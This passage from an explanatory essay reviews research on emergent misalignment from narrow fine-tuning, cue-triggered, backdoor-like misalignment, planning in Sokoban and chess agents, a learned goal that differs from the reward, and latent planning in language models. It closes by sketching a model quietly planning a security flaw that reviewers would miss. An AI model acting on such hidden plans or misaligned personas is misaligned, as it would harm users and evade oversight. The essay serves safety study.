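*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, supports this explanation. The team reproduced the effect with insecure code, with wrong advice on health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They then examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. One feature responded most strongly to quotes from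 morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models made them behave better.

These interventions are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including villains, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers makes the villain more active because a villain would be likely to write them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for texts associated with these features and found stories about villains and domination. Developers could filter out such stories, but the search does not show that this would work, and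 filtering would remove a good deal of fiction.

Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with far fewer examples than had caused it. They took the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. They give the total as 120 examples, although 35 × 4 is 140. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. When they used correct health advice instead, the same number of steps reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%.

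*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), partly by the discoverers of the effect, showed that such tests can miss much of the problem. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions. When the team asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, 22% of answers were misaligned even with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

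The cue for misaligned answers can also be unrelated to code. After training on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. Mixing in good data had thus taught the model to misbehave only on a cue, much as a backdoor does.

Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After 10,000 harmless conversations, a model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when questions included the coding cue, and about a tenth as often without it. OpenAI's reversal with 120 examples was probably less complete than it looked, because OpenAI's questions did not include such a cue. But the result with 10,000 conversations suggests that enough good examples remove most of the misalignment.

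Checking a model's activations may reveal misalignment that ordinary questions miss. Wang and colleagues found that the villain feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although their behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later found misaligned answers at the same percentage when they added the coding cue. The two teams used different harmless data, so the match is only suggestive, but it gives developers a reason to check activations as well as answers.

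### How reliably the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, since any fine-tuning can weaken safeguards a little. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two open-weight models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one of the two. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found lower alignment in four large models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, after training on insecure code.

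Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during fine-tuning and found that they usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task and avoided any measurable misalignment. Stopping early is an easy precaution, but like other methods that rely on ordinary tests, it can miss misalignment that those tests don't detect. When they tried prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, one of the two large open-weight models did about as badly after an early stop as after full training.

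Small models can become misaligned too, at least with other training data or methods. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that such rates depend on the training data, the model and the set-up. It also warns that two models with the same rate may misbehave differently. One might mainly give harmful advice while another talks about seizing power. Developers should therefore not treat any single percentage as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

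### Behaviour takes less data than knowledge

The amounts of data in these experiments differ enormously:

| Effect of the data | Amount | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Added a backdoor that produces gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | 600 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Caused broad misalignment (Betley and colleagues) | 6,000 examples | GPT-4o |
| Reversed it on ordinary tests (Wang and colleagues) | about 120 examples | GPT-4o |
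| Did not fully restore filtered knowledge (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million tokens | 6.9 billion parameters |

The fine-tuning text that failed to restore the filtered knowledge was over 700 times as long as the text that created a backdoor. The experiments used different models and measures, so this ratio is only a rough guide. But the difference makes sense, because producing gibberish requires no knowledge, and GPT-4o had already learned from its pretraining text how villains talk. A few examples can change when a model uses an ability it already has, for better or worse, but it has to learn a body of facts piece by piece.

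Developers can best keep dangerous knowledge out of a model during pretraining, because it is hard to add later. Behaviour can change at any stage, and Wang and colleagues advise developers to check data most carefully near the end of training. At that point, a few hundred good examples can change behaviour a lot, but developers need to test the model afterwards with prompts that resemble any bad data it may have seen.

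All three main results came from safety research that relied on products of capabilities research, including GPT-4o and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues needed models of several sizes to show that the number of documents stays nearly constant, but their largest was far smaller than the frontier models of 2025. O'Brien and colleagues also trained only small models, though they used stronger ones to help build the keyword list, write questions and produce the false texts about biological threats.

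Emergent misalignment comes closest of these findings to having needed a large model, but it is capability-assisted rather than frontier-dependent. Betley and colleagues found it in GPT-4o, and insecure code produces it reliably only in very large models. Researchers who had tried the same data only on small models might well have concluded that the data were harmless. But Turner and colleagues showed that the general phenomenon also occurs in small models.

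## Planning in a game-playing agent that was given no world model

The commenter under Sotala's post also hoped that capabilities research would reveal how long-term planning emerges. Developers can build planning into a system by giving it a world model and a search procedure that tries out actions in that model. Research on a puzzle game shows that training can also produce planning in an agent that was given neither, so leaving those parts out doesn't guarantee that a system won't plan.

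In Sokoban, a player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The version in these experiments has four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner stays there for good, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box can also block the only corridor to another box. If the blocking box lands on a target, the mistake earns a reward even though it makes the level impossible to finish.

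### An agent without a built-in planner

*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) examined whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan through reinforcement learning alone. This was capabilities research, aimed at agents that perform better. A "model-free" agent has no explicit world model, unlike DeepMind's MuZero, which learns one and searches through its predictions.

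The agent, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. At each internal step, or tick, a layer of the network updates each square's numbers using those of the square and its eight neighbours, along with a rough summary of the whole board. The standard version has three layers and runs three ticks before each move. It then outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of the reward still to come. Nothing in the design requires the network to predict the next position or compare sequences of moves.

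DRC agents nevertheless behave as if they plan. They outperform MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more levels when researchers make them stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives the network extra ticks of computation before its first move. But this behaviour could also come from many learned rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC agent to test whether it plans. They trained the agent for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

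### What counts as planning

The usual definition of planning in reinforcement learning requires an explicit world model, so it would exclude the DRC agent. Bush and colleagues instead define an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences by any method, and is influenced by them when it acts.

To look for plans, the team guessed that the agent might store them by marking each square of the board with the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the team ran the agent to the end of each level and then labelled the earlier positions.

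They trained a linear probe for each layer to predict these labels from the 32 numbers in the agent's memory for a single square. Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. The team therefore used macro F1, which scores each of the five labels separately, counting both false alarms and misses, and averages the results. A probe that always answered "never" would score less than 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

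The probes did best in the second layer, where they scored about 0.86 for the agent's steps and 0.93 for box pushes. Baseline probes that saw only the contents of the same square on the board scored 0.23 and 0.25, but this baseline is weak because one square contains almost no information about a route. When the team gave all the probes a 3-by-3 patch, the baseline rose to 0.46 and 0.52, while the probes on the agent's memory scored up to 0.90 and 0.95. The agent had thus combined information from distant squares into a local record of its own future moves.

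The method can also provide evidence against a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores a list of moves, such as "left in two steps' time, up in three". Probes for such a list had 64 times as many parameters as those for single squares, but did only slightly better than their baseline. The agent apparently plans routes on a map of the board instead.

### How plans form and change

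The team used the probes to display the agent's plan after every tick. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. This is bidirectional search, which suits Sokoban because every route has an obvious start and end.

The agent also revised its routes. In one level it first marked a short path through a corridor, where the box would have blocked the way to another box and target, but a few ticks later it had switched to a longer path that worked. When two routes led to the same target, it redirected one of them. When the team added a wall across a planned route mid-level, the agent found a way around it, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route.

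These examples are the main evidence for the second requirement, that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are weaker evidence than the probe scores. The team designed the levels by hand and chose which ones to show, and a changing plan doesn't prove that the agent predicted the consequences of the old one. Further support comes from levels the team built with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another box next to a target at its entrance. Pushing the nearer box onto its target blocks the corridor. If the agent searches backward from the far end, it should need more time to discover this in longer corridors, and it did. It solved at least half the levels with the shortest corridor without any extra time, but had to stand still for three steps to solve at least half with the longest corridor, which was seven times as long.

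### Steering the agent by changing its plan

To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed the agent's memory in 200 levels where it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route and, without interference, took the short one. A trained probe has a list of 32 weights for each of its five values. Adding the list for one value to the agent's memory for a square makes the probe more likely to read that value there. The team added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. In another 200 levels, they did the same for a box that the agent could push along either of two routes. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they repeated both experiments with random weights of similar size.

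| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can stop the agent from taking it. The trained weights still did much better, and the agent's decoded plans changed along with its behaviour.

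The team also used interventions to help the agent. The agent failed all 200 levels with the blocked-corridor trap unless it had extra time to think. Adding the weights for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the nearer box aside, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. This is particularly good evidence that the agent uses the plan, because simply disrupting a network is unlikely to make it solve a puzzle it had been failing.

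### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose memory contained clearer plans also gained more from standing still for five steps. That fits the idea that the agent uses the extra time to improve its plans, but many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence.

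*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a DRC agent trained for much longer, 2 billion steps. The agent began to benefit from extra thinking time within the first 70 million steps. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, probably because the agent had learned to solve more of the medium levels without extra time. A developer who wanted to catch planning as it emerged would therefore have had to check within the first 4% of training.

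### How the network builds a plan

Probes show what a network's memory contains, but not how the network computes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, June 2025) worked out much of the computation from the weights of the agent that had trained for 2 billion steps. The paper found that 59 of the 96 channels in the agent's memory store routes. Each channel holds one number per square, and a high number in a "push right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right.

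The network first puts high numbers next to boxes and targets. At each update, a small grid of weights called a kernel copies the high number in the "push right" channel one square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Mirror-image kernels extend routes backward from the targets. Weaker kernels pass a route from one direction's channel to another's, so routes turn mainly when they can't continue straight.

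When a route runs into a wall, the network puts a negative number there. The kernels carry this number back along the route and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can grow. If two routes start in different directions from the same box, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. When they erased the information that the 59 route channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. In one large level, they changed the negative numbers at a wall to positive ones, and the network's route then went through the wall.

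This account confirms the bidirectional search that Bush and colleagues had inferred from pictures of plans. It also strengthens the case that the agent evaluates its routes, because it shows how the network detects and removes impossible ones. The kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a world model, although nobody designed the network to have one.

Taufeeque and colleagues criticise the earlier probes for mixing the route channels with others that merely correlate with them. They compared both methods by trying to change the agent's next move at 10,000 points in play. Editing the box channels directly succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the probes. For the agent's own steps, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. These results correct the details of the earlier work more than its conclusion, since Bush and colleagues had already changed whole routes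 with their probes. The 20.7% does not contradict the success rates of over 90% in the earlier experiment, because the two teams studied separately trained agents and used different tests.

The team could not explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan. But they found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more agents they trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism is not an accident of one training run.

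### A learned preference that differs from the reward

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the DRC agent is a real example of a "mesa-optimizer", a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The claim bears directly on safety because such a system might pursue a goal that differs from the one its developers rewarded.

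The evidence is that the training reward penalised every step, but the numbers in the route channels do not reflect a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects box and target first. To show this, the team started the network with two partly drawn routes of 7 and 13 squares, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When the team left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

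The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a network can learn a stand-in for its reward that works in training and fails in unusual cases. It is less clear whether the agent has a goal in any stronger sense. The same numbers represent a route and determine whether that route wins out over others, so the team did not find a separate goal that someone could read or replace.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

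A second example is the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that, in tactical puzzles with one clearly best line of play, the network represents later moves of that line before it outputs the first one. Altering its activations at the squares where those later moves would land had an unusually large effect on its choice. The study did not work out the mechanism or test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does consider several, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that the network's learned preferences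 about moves can override its look-ahead. A safety inspector who finds a plan in a network's activations therefore can't be sure that the network will follow it.

### What developers and regulators can use

The most useful result for safety is that a developer can't rule out planning just because a system was given no world model or search procedure. The DRC agent is a clear counterexample, and one is enough to establish this. A regulator who applied stricter rules only to systems with those parts would miss this agent.

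Bush and colleagues also give developers a test for planning, in which they guess how a system might store its plans, probe for them, watch them form, and change them to see whether behaviour follows. A positive result is convincing because each step can fail, but a negative result is much weaker evidence because the initial guess may be wrong. If Bush's team had looked only for a list of future moves, they would have found almost nothing and might have concluded that the agent doesn't plan.

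An inspector could in principle use the probes to stop an irreversible push before the agent makes it. This would work imperfectly even in Sokoban, because the decoded plans often contain errors, most of which the agent later corrects. An inspector who reacted to every bad route would interrupt the agent over plans it was about to correct.

The same knowledge can make agents stronger. The interventions in the corridor levels improved the agent's play without further training. Taufeeque and colleagues found that multiplying some of the network's weights by 1.2 increased the size of the largest zigzag levels it could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. Bush and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to let agents learn their own search methods than to give them a hand-written one. Developers who did this would have more systems whose planning they had to work out after training.

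This work didn't require a frontier model. The DRC agent is small, and each probe for a single square has only 160 parameters. The researchers did need an agent good enough to plan, which capabilities research had provided in 2019. Nobody established that the agent plans until six years later, although doing so required further analysis, not a stronger agent.

### From an 8-by-8 grid to other agents

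Sokoban is an unusually good place to look for planning. The whole board is visible, every move has a predictable result, and a push affects only nearby squares. The DRC agent's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. The memory of an agent that browses the web or writes software doesn't match its environment in this way, so anyone testing it for planning would first have to guess what its plans consist of.

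Bush and colleagues also found similar signs of planning in a ResNet, a more common kind of image-processing network that has no memory and passes each position once through 24 blocks of layers. Its planned box routes became clearer up to about the tenth block and its plan for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, as if it planned the pushes first and then worked out how to walk to them. They show its plans for four levels, and in two of these the plan was complete by the tenth block. They also have preliminary results for a simplified Pac-Man, though that is also a game on a grid.

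Planning therefore doesn't depend on the DRC agent's repeated ticks, but these experiments can't show how common planning is among trained networks. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment. Training probably favours planning when early mistakes are hard to recover from and the agent can predict the results of its actions, as in Sokoban and chess. Developers who train agents for long tasks with lasting consequences have reason to expect planning, but they would need to test those agents directly.

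## Planning ahead inside language models

In Sokoban, researchers could look for plans on the board. Text has no board, but they can use rhyme instead, because a rhyming line has to end with a known sound at a known place. They can check whether a language model selects the rhyming word before it starts the line, and whether the rest of the line leads up to that word.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

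Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran this check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model answered, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

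To look inside the model, they used a transcoder. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called an MLP then processes the information at each token separately. A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate an MLP in a more readable form. From the MLP's input h it computes

z = f(W_enc × h + b_enc)

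output = W_dec × z + b_dec

where f is a simple function such as setting negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b until the output resembles the MLP's, while keeping almost all the numbers in z at zero. Each number in z is a feature, like the villain feature that OpenAI found in GPT-4o with a similar tool. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

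The features showed that the model had planned ahead. At the line break before the second line, features for words ending in an "it" sound had already activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

The team then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and also dropped the comparison that led up to the rabbit, writing that the man's hunger "was a powerful habit". Adding a feature taken from another poem could make it end the line with "green". The edit worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

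These interventions are good evidence that the model planned the line, since one edit changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters.

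### What counts as latent planning

Latent planning is planning in a model's activations that the model does not write out. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rabbit experiment into a general definition. A model plans latently if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later.
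- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce a lead-up that suits the word or concept.

Earlier researchers often counted it as evidence of planning if a probe could predict a later word from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no plan. The second condition excludes another kind of false positive. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the model has not chosen "is" to prepare for "Austin".

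They also tested the objection by asking models to continue short stories with a sentence that introduced an animal. They trained probes to predict the animal from activations at the end of the prompt. In Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, the probes reached a macro F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 on the four most common animals. They then replaced those activations with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The intervention covered only the last token of the prompt, so the choice may have depended on information elsewhere. Even so, the probes had mostly found information that the model did not use at that point.

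### "An" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen applied their definition to Qwen-3, a family of open-weight models. They chose tasks in which a short word has to agree with a later one. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant". It has to write "an" before "accountant", and the only reason to choose "an" over "a" is the noun that will follow.

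All the models did well when the right article was "a". Those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never wrote "an", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes did, and the 14-billion-parameter model was right on over 80% of the "an" examples. In a second task, which asked how many dogs were left after some had gone, the small models gave the right number but the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", which shows that their problem was not a lack of knowledge.

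The transcoders showed how the largest of these models chose the article. Features for accounting were active before it wrote "an", and they activated further features that made "an" more likely. To test whether these features affected the choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in examples the models had got right. The probability of the correct article fell, but only where that article was "an". They also multiplied the features by five in examples the models had got wrong, and the probability of a correct "an" rose sharply. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

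The boost also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These models had the beginnings of the same mechanism, but far fewer of the relevant features were active in the examples they got wrong.

The feature for "accountant" raises the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features that select the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether it might instead do so directly, without planning, simply because it resembles the model's internal code for "an". They boosted such features while holding all others fixed, so that only direct effects remained, and the boost did harm as often as it helped. Another explanation without planning is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is hard to rule out for this example but much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found a similar mechanism.

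The mechanism did not extend to every task of this kind. When the models had to choose "el" or "la" before a Spanish noun, even the largest wrote "la" in at most 60% of the cases where it was correct. The researchers found few planning features to intervene on, perhaps because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish.

### Qwen-3 looks for its rhyme late

Couplets require a model to plan over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines and had them complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, it wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention heads to the last word of the first line to retrieve its sound. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, the larger models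 produced the rhyme more than two tokens too early. When the researchers suppressed the features, those models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously completed correctly.

The team also replaced the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line with those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition for planning. To test the second, the team removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it finished each. The altered line should have made the new rhyme easier to reach, but it hardly did, so the changed words were not leading up to the rhyme.

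The larger models showed signs of planning short phrases. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in the middle of ordinary stories, the model sometimes wrote a fitting phrase, such as "a recurring dream" for "dream". But even for the model with 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and had a suitable lead-up.

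### Information at the line break that most models don't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information models encode about a coming rhyme with the information they use. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Using 1,000 couplets, they trained some linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break and others to predict it from activations at the first token of the new line. If a model only accumulated information as it wrote, the first-token probes should do at least as well as the line-break probes.

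In the largest model of each family, the probe at the line break did better. Its advantage was clearest in Gemma-3, where it grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage could have been zero. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency, so the result was specific to rhyme.

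Ma and Rui then patched activations from one run into another to test whether the models use this information. They might replace the activations from a first line ending in "fright" with those from the same line ending in "fear", then count how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results of replacing the activations in all layers, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break.

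| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Intervening at the line break had an effect only in the largest Gemma-3 model. When the team patched one layer at a time, this effect peaked at layer 33, at a rate of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). Around layer 30, influence shifted from the last word of the first line to the line break, as if the model had copied the rhyme there.

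To find which components do the copying, Ma and Rui ranked attention heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Patching the top three had almost no effect, but patching the top five changed the rhyme 46% of the time. In a stricter test, they passed on only the information these heads had taken from the last word, and the rate rose to 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations at layer 33. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

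The interval is wide because all the patching results rest on five pairs of prompts, although steering experiments with many more prompts gave the same pattern. It is also uncertain how much Gemma-3 normally relies on the copy. The patch shows that a rhyme placed at the line break can determine the ending, but without the patch the model may produce the rhyme another way. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026, *What's the plan?*) found evidence of this. When they stopped later tokens from attending to the line break, the same model still rhymed well, and it failed only when they also blocked attention to the last word.

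### Whether planning grows with scale

Maar and colleagues reach a broader conclusion than the other two teams. They call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one token. To turn an "-ick" rhyme into an "-ain" rhyme, for example, they would add

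1.5 × (average activation in "-ain" lines − average activation in "-ick" lines)

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. That alone is weak evidence of planning, because the steering may only change the word that the model has to rhyme with. A model that computes the rhyme from that word only at the end of the second line would respond the same way.

The better evidence of planning comes from the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the models had no reason to rhyme, yet every model chose a word with the intended sound more often than chance. The same held for lines written under steering toward a new rhyme, where the earlier words had come to suit that rhyme.

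This seems to contradict the weak backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3, but the tests differ. They kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, so the steering may have produced the rhyme regardless of the words before it. Their method of finding rhyme features also missed many of them. The test by Maar and colleagues is probably more sensitive, but it also counts small effects that would do little to help a model write a good couplet.

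The teams also got different results for the choice between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues found that steering a model towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" shifted its choice of article in all 23 models. In the other study, the smallest Qwen-3 models never wrote "an" on their own. Maar and colleagues had put two sample answers in the prompt, one with each article, which may have helped small models. Steering can also strengthen a signal that is normally too weak to affect the model's choice.

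The 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model plans on some tasks but not others. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it the carrot line, and it replied with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word, so the model had improvised. It did plan on some programming problems. When asked for the largest number that a set of digits can form, it represented "sort" before it wrote any code. When the team suppressed the "sort" feature, the model wrote a different program, which didn't sort the digits and failed the tests.

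Planning in these experiments tends to grow with scale. Larger models represent rhymes more clearly at the line break, choose articles better and adapt more words to a planned ending. Maar and colleagues also found that instruction fine-tuning strengthened planning. But size doesn't predict whether a model uses the line break to plan. Gemma-2 9B responds to steering there, according to Maar and colleagues, while Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 70B don't respond to Ma and Rui's patches. Architecture or training must also matter, though nobody has identified the difference.

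Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan one task at a time. Planning takes a lot of resources, so a network learns it only after exhausting simpler ways of reducing its loss, and starts with common tasks. This would explain why a model can plan ahead when choosing between "a" and "an" but not when writing a couplet. It also means that a regulator can't infer from a model's size whether it plans, and that a developer who finds no planning in one task has learned little about whether the model plans in others.

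### From a rhyme to a long-term goal

Choosing an article or a rhyme is very far from pursuing a goal over weeks. These plans concern one word and cover at most a line of verse. None of the experiments found a plan that persisted from one reply to another, competed with the user's instructions or served a purpose of the model's own. A long-term plan also has to hold up when something unexpected happens, and nothing unexpected happens while a model writes a rhyming line.

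There is also a general reason to doubt that unwritten plans can be very elaborate. As Maar and colleagues report, Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system that takes constant time for each token can't do principled reasoning by itself. Their argument suggests that a complicated plan would have to spread over many tokens or appear in the text, but it doesn't rule out the simple plans in these studies.

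Hanna and Ameisen concede much of this. They mention the risk of scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal, but report little complex planning in Qwen-3. Their results are therefore mildly reassuring about models of that size.

Even a short unwritten plan can be harmful. The "sort" example shows that a model can settle on part of a program before it writes the first word. A model could in principle settle on a security flaw in the same way, then write harmless-looking lines that prepare for it. A reviewer reading the code as it appeared would see those lines before the flaw. None of these teams observed a model doing this, but the plan would be roughly as long as the ones they did observe.

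Pretraining may also have kept planning weak in most of these models, because it always supplies the correct previous words. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" incurs some loss on that token, but it never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from whatever it has written, so a poor early choice can spoil the result. Hanna and Ameisen think this may create more pressure to plan, though they did not test it. The short plans in Qwen-3 may therefore not be typical of models trained heavily as agents.

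### A test for unwritten plans

Safety researchers gain a way to test for a plan that appears nowhere in a model's text. They change a suspected plan and check whether both the outcome and the words leading up to it change accordingly. Bush and colleagues used a similar test on the Sokoban agent.

Interventions are essential for testing whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. In Qwen3-32B, a probe would find the coming rhyme at the line break, but overwriting those activations would not block the "plan", because the model takes the rhyme from somewhere else. A developer who tells a regulator that a model's hidden plans can be detected and stopped should therefore have to show the results of interventions.

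The test is also becoming easier to run. Training transcoders for even a modest model takes days on an expensive chip, but steering needs only example prompts. A few examples were often enough for the most capable models that Maar and colleagues tested, and sometimes a single pair was enough.

It is harder to know what to look for. All these researchers knew that the model had to produce a rhyme, an article or a working program. Someone looking for a secret goal would not know what it was. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from an action, such as a refusal or a suspicious suggestion, and tracing back the features that caused it. This might reveal a goal nobody had guessed, but they have not tried it. Tracing also often fails, even on simple prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

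This research depended on earlier capabilities research, which produced the models. Researchers could compare models of different sizes because developers had released several sizes of the same family. The work did not depend on a frontier model, since the first clear case came from Anthropic's lightweight model and researchers have since found forward and backward planning in open models. The result is capability-assisted because the effects are easier to find in larger models.

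Almost all the evidence therefore comes from models well below the frontier, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. If latent planning keeps growing with scale, the strongest current models may plan further ahead than any model in these studies. Checking this requires access to the models' activations, so the companies that own the models would have to run the tests themselves or give outside researchers access.

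## Long tasks and where long-horizon behaviour comes from

Safety researchers worry more about plans that run for months or years than about a rhyme planned one line ahead, because in that time a system could gather resources, wait for a good moment and stop people from interfering. The argument for this concern is mostly theoretical, but there is also evidence about how long a task models can complete and what happens when a developer lets one work alone for days.

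### The case against long-term planning agents

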